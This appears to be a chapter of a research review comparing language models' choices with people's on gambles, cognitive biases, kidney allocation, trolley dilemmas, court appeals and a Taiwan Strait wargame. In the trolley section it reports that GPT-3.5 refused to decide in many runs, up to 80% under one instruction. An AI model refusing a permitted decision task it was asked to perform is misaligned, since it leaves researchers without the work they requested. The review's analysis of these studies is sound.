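Sun and colleagues' models were close to the human average, which seems odd if people are generally risk-averse and the newest models are nearly risk-neutral. The two studies tested different models, and most of Mikaelson and colleagues' were newer. But both results could hold even for the same model, because the studies measured different things.

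For the drone and investment tasks, Sun and colleagues made a five-category risk scale by sorting the choices that people and models had made. A score of 3 therefore means a middling amount of risk compared with the other players, not risk neutrality. All the players could be too cautious to maximise expected value and still receive scores across the whole scale.

Sun and colleagues' tasks also gave players no odds from which to calculate the best choice. A model that does this calculation when a prompt gives the probabilities has to choose some other way when the prompt describes only gusts of wind or recent share prices.

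*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares how 20 models and 360 people made the same choices between gambles, presented with either stated odds or a list of past payoffs. Across versions of the task, the choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who always maximises the expected payoff. For people, the correlation was 0.14. No leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. When a list of past payoffs replaced the stated odds, every leading model's choices became more like people's, although the reasoning models' choices shifted much less than the others'.

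The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, similar to classic ones where people's choices depart from expected value, so 0.14 probably understates how well expected value predicts human choices in general. Still, people and models faced the same options, so the comparison is more direct than one between Sun and colleagues' tasks and Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles.

A familiar setting can also make a normally risk-neutral model cautious. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, the model managed a pension fund for teachers and chose between a sure return and an even chance of earning 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse in this scenario, although they were close to neutral in the others. The same models might therefore look much more like people in an investment task than in a gamble without context. Testing this would require giving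 the same people and models both kinds of decision.

### Biases in preferences and in beliefs

The certainty equivalent describes how much risk someone accepts, but people's attitudes to risk also change with how a choice is described. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people imagined that they had received $1,000, and most chose a sure $500 more over an even chance of $1,000 more or nothing. In a second question, they imagined that they had received $2,000, and most chose an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing over a sure loss of $500.

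The two questions offer the same final amounts. The sure option leaves $1,500 in both, and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who cared only about their final wealth would have no reason to switch. The people who did switch were risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave this and 15 other well-known problems to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. Six concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk, loss or delay. The other ten concerned beliefs, where probability or logic provides a correct answer. One of the belief problems tested the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of heads makes tails more likely on the next toss of a fair coin.

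Each model answered each problem 100 times, and the answers were sorted into three groups. "Rational" answers followed standard economic theory, "human-like" answers matched the most common human error, and the rest were "other". The table shows how many problems got mostly human-like or mostly rational answers from the four largest recent models.

| Model | Preference problems with mostly human-like answers | Belief problems with mostly rational answers |
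| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

These four models were 23 percentage points less likely than older models to answer the preference problems rationally, but 41 points more likely to answer the belief problems rationally. The more capable models were thus better at probability but no less prone to human-like inconsistencies in their preferences.

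"Human-like" here means matching the most common human answer, not the range of human answers. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched between the two $500 questions in all 100 of their runs, and Llama 3 70B never did. Most of the other results were also close to 0% or 100%. In the original experiment, 69% of people gambled on the loss, so at least 31% did not show the full pattern, and a model that always switches does not represent them.

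Bini and colleagues also used a narrow definition of "rational". For the two $500 questions, they counted a model's answers as rational only if it took the sure option both times. But both options in each question are worth the same on average, so a risk-neutral player would have no preference between them, and any pair of answers would be rational for that player.

The rational answers to belief problems may partly reflect training data, because the problems are famous and Bini and colleagues kept their original content. A forecasting task with newly generated data is a better check. Models received a chart of a series in which each value depended partly on the previous one, and predicted what came next. People usually overestimate how long the effect of a high or low value will last. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly avoided this error when forecasting one step ahead but made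 it when forecasting five steps ahead. Their one-step forecasts also became more biased when the prompt included the formula behind the series, which had made no difference to people's forecasts.

The increasingly human-like preferences seem to conflict with the later trend towards risk neutrality, but the difference may come from whether the models reasoned before answering. Bini and colleagues' prompt required the models to choose before explaining, so they could not write out a calculation first. Mikaelson and colleagues found that earlier GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when they reasoned before answering. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, describing the same gamble as a gain or a loss strongly affected conversational models but had little effect on reasoning models. A current reasoning model would probably not switch between the two $500 questions as reliably as GPT-4 did,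 though none of these studies tested that directly.

Bini and colleagues tried to correct the biases with instructions, but had limited success. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility raised the share of rational answers to preference problems by about 4 percentage points. They then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the model to avoid the mistakes described in the summary. On the three problems based on those findings, this lowered the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points compared with the first instruction alone.

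## Moral dilemmas and the allocation of scarce organs

A choice between two patients who need the same kidney can't be judged against a calculated expected value, as a gamble can. Researchers can still estimate what a person or a model values from many such choices, because the patients differ in several ways and favouring one attribute often means giving up another.

### How paired choices reveal weights

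The usual tool is a *logistic choice model*, which gives each attribute a weight and converts the weighted differences between two patients into a probability. For patients A and B and two attributes:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*S*)), with *S* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂

Each *d* is A's advantage over B on one attribute, such as how many years younger A is or how many fewer drinks A has a day. It is negative if B has the advantage. Each *w* is the weight of that attribute. A computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

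Suppose that 72% of people choose a 32-year-old over a 55-year-old when both drink the same amount, and that 69% choose the patient who has one drink fewer a day when both are the same age. The model scores each advantage as the logarithm of the odds that people choose the patient who has it. Being 23 years younger is worth ln(72/28) = 0.94, or 0.041 a year, and having one drink fewer a day is worth ln(69/31) = 0.80. If patient A is 32 and has two drinks a day, and patient B is 55 and has none, A's score is 0.94 − 2 × 0.80 = −0.66, so the model predicts that 34% of people will choose A.

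The ratio of the weights gives the trade-off, which here is about 20 years of age for one daily drink. Their overall size shows how uniform the choices are. Multiplying both weights by five leaves the trade-off unchanged but cuts A's share from 34% to 4%. If every answer goes the same way, no finite weight fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. Language models often give such uniform answers, so some researchers instead report the share of choices each patient receives.

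### Early comparisons with the Moral Machine

Early comparisons used the Moral Machine's dilemmas about driverless cars. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like people, the models broadly preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people on some other preferences. The models also tended to be more uncompromising than people, which in a choice model would mean larger weights with mostly the same signs. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) later extended the comparison to 52 models.

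These results may partly reflect how the questions were laid out. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that answers changed even when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that the earlier claims about models' moral judgments do not hold up. A tendency to pick the first case only shrinks the estimated weights if the order is random, but it biases them if one kind of victim tends to come first. Still, *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) also reports that models often give decisive answers to Moral Machine dilemmas where people are uncertain.

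### Nine models and one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini et al., 2025) tested nine models on dilemmas that earlier researchers had put to people. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, whose makers have since released newer models. According to a Penn State University news article, also titled *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), the human participants had no specified medical training, so their answers are a reference for lay opinion, not for the judgment of transplant doctors.

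One set of dilemmas, from a 2021 study by McElfresh and colleagues, has 14 pairs of patients who differ in age, drinks per day before diagnosis or number of dependents. Each model went through the set 60 times. Like most people, the models chose younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they disagreed about dependents. When both patients were 32-year-old non-drinkers, one with one dependent and the other with two, GPT-4o always chose the patient with two. In 92% of runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with one dependent, against the human preference.

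People chose the less popular patient of a pair in 17.3% of their answers. Among the eight models with published figures, the rate ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of the human variation may come from people changing their minds. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of models' healthcare decisions, notes that individuals' kidney choices are unstable as well as diverse.

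Dickerson and colleagues also report that changing the temperature reversed most models' choices in two of the 14 pairs. The reversals probably come from a labelling error. The answers at temperatures of 0 and 2 match each other but not those at 1, and swapping the results for the two pairs removes most of the reversals.

The test of how the models ranked the attributes used a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, in which 289 people compared eight patients in every possible pairing. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The table shows how often each patient was chosen over the other seven. The last column shows the results under a strict rule that ranks patients by age first, then by drinking, and by health only to break ties.

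| Patient | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Strict age-first rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 74% | 81% | 86% |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 57% | 72% | 71% |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 29% | 53% | 57% |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 72% | 47% | 43% |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 43% | 31% | 29% |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 22% | 16% | 14% |
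| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 1% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 came very close to a strict rule of putting age before drinking. People also generally put age first, but they might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious health condition. Many of the models, including GPT-4o, put drinking before age.

These rankings depend on how the models were questioned. The models could see their own earlier answers. This setup mirrored the human experiments but may have encouraged the models to stick to one rule. When each comparison came in a new conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first in every case.

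The most contested dilemmas came from a 2024 study by Boerstler and colleagues, with 150 respondents. When one patient was better on every attribute, over 90% of people typically agreed, and the models agreed with them. When the attributes conflicted, most models often sided against the human majority. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity.

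### Adding a coin toss

Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the 14-pair experiment with a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it at a fairly even rate across the dilemmas, while the models hardly ever chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more than the other models, but much less than people. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed the results somewhat for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare in all the models.

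Even when models did show indecision, their responses were uniform. For one pair of patients who differed only in their drinking habits, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B flipped the coin in every separate conversation.

People's coin flips were spread evenly across easier and harder dilemmas, which suggests that they did not flip only when two patients had nearly equal claims. Hosseini told Fetzer that people may not want to accept agency, meaning responsibility for the outcome. A model that rarely flips the coin may lack that reluctance, so it has not necessarily misjudged how close the decision is.

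Further training on human choices brought small open models' choices closer to people's. The data came from 132 people who made 40 choices each, 30 used for training and 10 for testing. Without the coin option, Qwen3-14B's accuracy in predicting the test choices rose from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a much simpler statistical method, reached 78%, so the remaining errors are probably due more to people's unpredictability than to the limits of language models.

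After training with the coin option, the models flipped coins, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient. Dickerson and colleagues interpret this as a failure to learn when indecision is appropriate, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. If people flipped a coin in a random 30% of cases, a model that did the same would match their rate exactly, yet 70% of its flips would still be in cases where the person had picked a patient.

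### Trolley dilemmas and moral instructions

In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. A *utilitarian* judges actions by their consequences and would pull the lever. A *deontologist* judges actions by duties and may hold that nobody is entitled to trade one life for others. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) put 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas to three OpenAI models, at least 25 times each.

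On average, people intervened 52% of the time, GPT-3.5 54%, o3-mini 76% and GPT-4 79%. GPT-3.5's close match is misleading, because it refused to decide in 24% of runs, which Engel and colleagues counted as not intervening. When it did decide, it intervened about 70% of the time. The models also matched people poorly in how their decisions changed between dilemmas. When people's intervention rate was 10 points higher in one dilemma than in another, the models' rate was only about 3 points higher on average.

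The human figures have serious weaknesses. Most come from neal.fun, a website where visitors play through absurd trolley problems, and the rest from a 2002 study by John Mikhail that had very few participants for some dilemmas. For the dilemma about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, the human benchmark is two people, neither of whom chose to push him.

Intervening is also not always the utilitarian choice. In one of the dilemmas, pulling the lever saves your best friend and kills five strangers. The averages therefore suggest that GPT-4 and o3-mini were more willing to act than people were, but they are weaker evidence that the models were more utilitarian.

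When GPT-4 was asked how many people would intervene, on a scale from 0 (almost none) to 6 (almost all), its average estimate was 3.24, close to the true figure of 3.27. Misjudging people in general therefore does not explain why it chose this way. As with opinion polls, a model can predict the human average well and still choose differently from people.

Engel and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving the model moral instructions. The deontological instruction described human dignity as absolute and ruled out any weighing of lives. The utilitarian instruction was to save as many lives as possible, and the balancing instruction treated dignity as important but open to compromise.

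| Instruction | GPT-3.5: refused to decide | GPT-4: intervened | o3-mini: intervened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24% | 79% | 76% |
| Deontological | 69% | 70% | 13% |
| Balancing | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| Utilitarian | 5% | 87% | 82% |

Only o3-mini followed the deontological instruction closely, and doing so moved its choices further from people's. Its rate went from 24 points above theirs to 39 points below, while GPT-4's went from 27 points above to 18 points above. The balancing instruction, which sounds closest to how many people think, barely changed o3-mini's choices and made GPT-4 intervene more.

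Whatever the instruction, GPT-4 almost always intervened, even when a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy one for the organs. But Engel and colleagues had adapted such cases to the trolley format, for example by adding that pulling a lever would save the patients, which may have obscured what the surgeon would have to do.

A 2026 journal version of the study adds four models from other companies. According to its abstract, reproduced in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias and responded little to them.

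### A stronger preference for inaction

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports almost the opposite tendency. The study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Where cost-benefit reasoning conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing. People also show this preference for inaction, called *omission bias*, but less strongly. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people, which fits their generosity in dictator games.

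In a second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", unlike people. Asking about the same dilemma in two ways can separate the two biases. Suppose a model answers "no" 90% of the time to "Should I act?" and 60% of the time to "Should I refrain from acting?" It favours action in 10% of its answers to the first question and 60% of its answers to the second. The average of 35% shows a preference for inaction, and the 50-point gap shows the bias towards "no". Both biases appeared again in a third experiment, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

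Post-training probably caused both biases. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but its base model and Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, did not. 404 Media quotes the paper's warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI", so training a chatbot to seem more ethical may not improve its moral advice.

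GPT-4 intervened readily in Engel and colleagues' study, yet it was also among the models in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the preprint of Cheung and colleagues' paper. The format may explain part of the contrast. The models in Engel and colleagues' study chose between intervening and doing nothing, so they could not show a bias towards answering "no". Many of the dilemmas in that study were also famous or deliberately absurd. Neither study isolates the effects of these differences, so the evidence does not support a general claim that language models are utilitarian or that they prefer inaction.

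Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied the consequences, emotions and relationships in a set of dilemmas. Nearly all of the 22 models shifted towards breaking the moral rule, but the changes that most affected the models differed from those that most affected people.

### Majority answers and consistent rules

When people disagree about a dilemma, a model can agree with most of them without matching the distribution of their answers. Suppose 60% of people would give the kidney to patient A. A model that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that picks A in 60% of its runs matches the human distribution, but agrees with a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Like the behavioural Turing test, a score based on agreement therefore favours the model that always picks A, even though its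 answers don't show that 40% of people would choose differently.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports that people split 27%, 34% and 39% across the three options in one trolley case, while ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose to pull the switch. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness across 1,618 real dilemmas, where models matched people's judgments only when people largely agreed. Dickerson and colleagues argue that uniform answers make one option look authoritative and make it harder to contest.

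On the other hand, an allocation rule ought to treat patients with the same claim alike, and a patient who is denied a kidney because of a random draw inside a chatbot has good reason to complain. Engel and colleagues list consistency across comparable cases as one of the attractions of machines. They also quote the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote that the legal system does not permit a judge to resolve a dilemma by flipping a coin.

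This is a strong reason against copying human variation in individual decisions, but it doesn't settle which rule to apply. A hospital could estimate weights from people's choices and always give the kidney to the patient with the higher score. In the example with two drinks a day, patient B would get the kidney every time, even though 34% of people would have chosen A. Anyone could inspect those weights and argue for different ones. A chatbot's rule is much harder to inspect and may not be consistent, as GPT-4o's switch from drinking to age shows.

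The rule also does not have to follow the human data, because those data describe how people respond and do not prescribe how a system should act. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) makes this point about the Moral Machine. The rule can even include a coin toss, as long as the toss applies to every pair of patients with equal claims.

A system can make consistent recommendations and still show that people disagree. Dickerson and colleagues suggest showing several plausible recommendations with calibrated frequencies, and recording cases where the model defers to a person. The frequencies would have to come from human data or from a model's predictions about people, because repeated runs of the models they tested would show almost no disagreement.

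## Judges and security experts

A chatbot that helps a court or a defence ministry does work normally done by trained professionals, so laypeople are a poor reference population for it. But judges and military planners are hard to recruit, and experiments with them are small. One solution is to give a model the same documents and question that professionals received in an earlier experiment.

### Comparing effects as well as answers

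Many of these experiments randomly vary one fact, such as whether a defendant shows remorse, and keep the rest of the case the same. The *treatment effect* is the difference this makes to people's choices. Researchers can calculate it for a model too, and compare the two:

Effect = share choosing an option with the fact − share choosing it without the fact

Gap = model's effect − experts' effect

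In this invented example, the option is upholding a conviction and the fact is a lack of remorse.

| | Remorseful defendant | Unrepentant defendant | Average | Effect | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | 60% | 80% | 70% | 20 points | |
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points | −20 points |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 40% | 20 points | 0 points |

Model A upholds as many convictions as the judges do, but remorse doesn't affect its decisions. Model B upholds far fewer convictions, but remorse affects its decisions exactly as much as it affects the judges'.

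Measuring how particular facts change decisions is especially useful in law, because lawyers who disagree about the right outcome of a case may still agree that certain facts should not influence it. But these effects can be hard to detect when a model is nearly certain of its answer. If an unsympathetic defendant raises the probability of upholding a conviction from 99.9% to 99.99%, a few dozen runs will show 100% in both conditions. Cases where the model's probability of upholding the conviction is closer to 50% are better tests.

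### A war crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) had adapted the appeal from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior general of aiding and abetting crimes against Muslim civilians, because he had supported the army that committed them. The main question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had directed his support at the crimes themselves.

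The judges received the trial judgment, a statement of agreed facts, briefs from both sides, the tribunal's statute and one earlier decision by its appeal judges. Spamann and Klöhn varied two things:

- **Precedent.** Half of the judges got a decision that specific direction was not necessary, which pointed towards affirming the conviction. The others got a decision that it was necessary, which pointed towards reversing it.
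- **Sympathy.** One version of the defendant was a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. The other was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

In two of the four conditions of this 2 × 2 design, precedent and sympathy lead to different decisions. In legal terms, a *formalist* judge follows the law regardless of such personal details. *Legal realists* hold that judges also respond to ideology, policy and their sense of what is right.

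| Precedent points to | Defendant | Decision that follows precedent | Decision that follows sympathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | Affirm | Affirm |
| Affirming | Sympathetic | Affirm | Reverse |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | Reverse | Affirm |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | Reverse | Reverse |

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but they affirmed the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the sympathetic one's. GPT-4o instead followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, and most of the other models Posner and Saran tried behaved similarly.

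GPT-4o did resemble law students. Spamann and Klöhn had also given the case to 91 students at elite US law schools, and reported in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) that the law was strongly associated with the students' decisions and sympathy was not. Comparing GPT-4o only with the students would have led to the conclusion that it decides much as legally trained people do. Holste and Spamann argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2023) that only highly realistic experiments, especially those with real judges, plausibly show how judges behave in court.

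Posner and Saran also tried and failed to make GPT-4o decide more like the federal judges by changing the prompt. They suggest this may be because its developer trained it to respect the rule of law, or because it learned the "official story" that judges and commentators tell, in which judges simply apply the law.

The original experiment offers some support for the second explanation. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's personal characteristics. A model that learned about judging from opinions like these would find little evidence that sympathy affects decisions. The official account of judging seems to mislead people too, since law professors in a survey predicted that the precedent would have the larger effect.

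### How little 31 judges can settle

About 15 judges saw each version of the defendant. If the shares affirming are near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 15 and 16 is:

1.96 × √(0.5²/15 + 0.5²/16) ≈ 0.35, or 35 percentage points

The true effect of sympathy could therefore plausibly be as small as 10 points or as large as 80. The evidence that precedent had no effect is also weak, because an experiment of this size would miss a true effect of 30 points more than half the time. The margin of error for the difference between the two effects is about 50 points, so the experiment alone can't firmly establish that sympathy influenced these judges more than the law did. The shares in a single condition are even less reliable, because each condition had about eight judges and one judge's vote changes the share by 12 or 13 points.

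Running the model more times doesn't solve this problem, because even if researchers knew GPT-4o's effect exactly, the gap would still have a margin of error of about 35 points, all from the judges. If GPT-4o's sympathy effect were near zero, the gap would be around −45 points. That is probably a real difference, but its size is very uncertain.

A larger experiment supports the finding about precedent. In *Judges in the Lab*, 299 judges from seven countries, including the United States, China and Germany, decided a similar appeal and set a prison sentence. With about 150 judges for each type of defendant, the margin of error falls to roughly 11 points. The effect of precedent was barely detectable, and it was estimated to be smaller than the effects of two legally irrelevant factors, the defendant's personal attributes and a suggested sentence length. So there is fairly good evidence that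 precedent influences GPT-4o more than it influences judges in this kind of case.

The model may also have seen the real case in training, but this doesn't easily explain the result. The tribunal's appeal judges reversed the real general's conviction, so a model that recalled the outcome would tend to reverse the conviction regardless of which precedent it received, whereas GPT-4o's decisions changed with the precedent.

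### A car accident and GPT-5

War crimes trials are far from most judges' daily work, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, which Klerman and Spamann (2022) had tested on 61 US federal judges for *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving. The court values her pain and suffering at $750,000, and the judge has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap.

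The answer depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts follow a *rule* and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a *standard*, a looser test under which they apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann designed the case so that this would be the state where both friends live. The accident always happened in the other state, so the two courts should always reach opposite answers. The experiment varied the court, the accident's location and which friend was more sympathetic, for a total of eight conditions.

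GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every case, while the judges followed it in 52% of cases. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that don't reason before answering, and they did only slightly worse.

With two possible answers, 52% looks like guessing, but several quite different ways of deciding would give nearly the same score.

| Way of deciding | Conditions decided correctly | What changes the decision |
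| --- | --- | --- |
| Apply the law of the court's own state on this question | 8 of 8 | The court and the accident's location |
| Always apply the law of the place of the accident | 4 of 8 | The accident's location |
| Always favour the injured passenger | 4 of 8 | Nothing |
| Always favour the more sympathetic friend | 4 of 8 | Sympathy |
| Toss a coin | 4 of 8 on average | Nothing but chance |

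Treatment effects can distinguish most of these. Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy, which counts against the fourth. According to a summary of their study posted by Lutzi (2023), the judges were somewhat biased towards the passenger, and those who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule instead. The low score may therefore come partly from judges applying a familiar rule in a court that does not use it.

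The experiment can't show whether judges departed from the standard because it was loose. Wyoming and South Dakota law differ in content as well as form, so the judges may have preferred the place-of-accident rule. A cleaner experiment would compare strict and loose versions of the same legal test.

If the law points to each state equally often, its effect on the choice of state is twice the compliance rate minus 100 points. This effect is 100 points for GPT-5 and about 4 for the judges, a gap of 96. The judges' effect has a margin of error of about 25 points, but even at the top of that range the gap would be around 70, so 61 judges are enough to establish a difference this large.

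The cause of the gap is harder to determine. The judges had 50 minutes to read the findings, two legal memoranda and the full text of every source cited in them. A model can process all of this much faster, so part of the gap may reflect time pressure rather than a different attitude to the law. Federal judges also have clerks to help with such research. GPT-5 may also have seen the human study in its training data, since the study was public before the model existed, but the correct answer follows from the documents, so the model did not need to remember it.

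### Error or discretion

Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in counting every departure from the law as an error, but they doubt that "error" is always the right word. A model that never departs from the law might be a better or worse judge than a human.

One reason to call departures errors is that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings towards the parties, and the public expects them to, as *Heart Versus Head* (2015) points out. Sympathy had no legal relevance to the general's appeal. If it changed the outcome, the losing side could hardly contest its influence, because the written reasons did not mention it. Some departures in the accident case were also plain mistakes. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture by Posner, mentions occasional factual or legal errors by the human judges.

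Legal realists reply that judges sometimes depart from rules for good moral or policy reasons, which helps the law develop and keeps it acceptable to the public. Posner and Saran take this side in a draft of *Judge AI* quoted by Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge. They write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". They also argue that the model is probably a worse judge than professionals because it decides like a student, and few people think students are better judges than professionals.

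The argument about students is weak. Students are unqualified to be judges for many reasons, such as inexperience with witnesses and procedure, but they could still be better than judges at applying an unfamiliar precedent to a set of facts.

A better argument for discretion is that the law in these experiments was less settled than the scoring suggests. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent they used as weak. The tribunal's appeal judges required specific direction when they freed the real general in 2013, then rejected the requirement in another case in 2014. A judge who gave little weight to one such decision was not obviously defying the law. South Dakota's standard also leaves room for judgment about which state has the most significant relationship to the case.

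Wyoming's rule leaves judges almost no discretion, so discretion is a poor explanation for departures from it. Compassion does not seem to explain the results of the accident case either. If judges had bent the law to help deserving people, they should have favoured the more sympathetic party, and they did not. Sympathy did matter in the war crimes case, but it affected whether judges found the general guilty at all, and remorse has no bearing on whether he directed his support at the crimes.

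Posner and Saran leave the question open in *Silicon Formalism*. They write that if the realists are right, a model's formalism is a danger to the rule of law, and developers would have to decide whether to train models on the law as written or as judges practise it. Posner was more definite in the lecture. He argued that models can't reliably explain their own decisions, that courts are part of a complex institutional structure that would be hard to replicate, and that models learn how judges justify decisions but not how they make them. For close calls, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

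In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested whether models can weigh a rule against fairness, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, used short cases in which following the rule conflicted with a just outcome. People balanced the two, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice.

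So how formalist these models are depends on the prompt, and they follow whichever instruction they get much further than people do. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models' answers, though it did change people's. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. A court that adopted one of these models would therefore have to set the balance between law and fairness in the model's instructions, before seeing the case.

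### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

People agree even less about the right answer in a military crisis, and real decisions are too rare to serve as a standard. Security experts therefore practise with *wargames*, simulated crises in which players choose how to respond. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed comparison of how experts and models behave in a wargame. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, who played in 48 teams.

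The players acted as senior US officials advising the president. In the first move, small Chinese militia vessels were harassing a US aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. Each team recommended when to fire and how far to rely on a new AI weapon that could choose targets and shoot by itself. In the second move, the weapon had fired on the vessels and killed Chinese fishermen, and the team planned a response. Teams could select any number of 21 actions across the two moves, including diplomacy, cyber operations and invasion.

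GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game 80 times in the main comparison. In each game, a single model wrote a discussion between six team members and then stated the team's choices. The prompt told the model to imitate human players as accurately as possible, so the results are only indirect evidence of how the models behave by default.

Lamparth and colleagues found considerable agreement overall. The rate at which GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from the experts' rate for 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of GPT-4 for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. But with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a difference must reach about 18 percentage points to be significant for an action that half the teams choose, so a significant difference is more informative than the lack of one. If the models chose exactly as experts do, chance would produce about one significant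 difference in 21. GPT-4 had 11 and GPT-4o had 12.

All three models favoured holding fire unless fired upon more than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon more often, though only to pick targets, with a human deciding whether to fire. In the second move, all three models chose to increase domestic weapons production more often than the experts did. Among the models, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at the Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than either of the other two, and it called up reserves or ordered a draft 52 points more often than GPT-4.

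The study also varied three facts at random: the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China was trying to escalate.

| Players | Weapon accuracy | Crew training | China's stance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | No effect | No effect | Effect |
| GPT-3.5 | No effect | Effect | Effect |
| GPT-4 | No effect | No effect | Effect |
| GPT-4o | No effect | No effect | Effect |

"Effect" here means a statistically significant one, so the table doesn't show whether the effects were equally large. It also doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 differed from the experts on crew training, because that requires testing the difference between their effects. Suppose better training made experts 15 points more likely to use the weapon, with a margin of error of 28 points, and GPT-3.5 25 points more likely, with a margin of 22. Only the second effect would be significant, but the 10-point difference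 between them would have a margin of about 36, so it wouldn't be significant.

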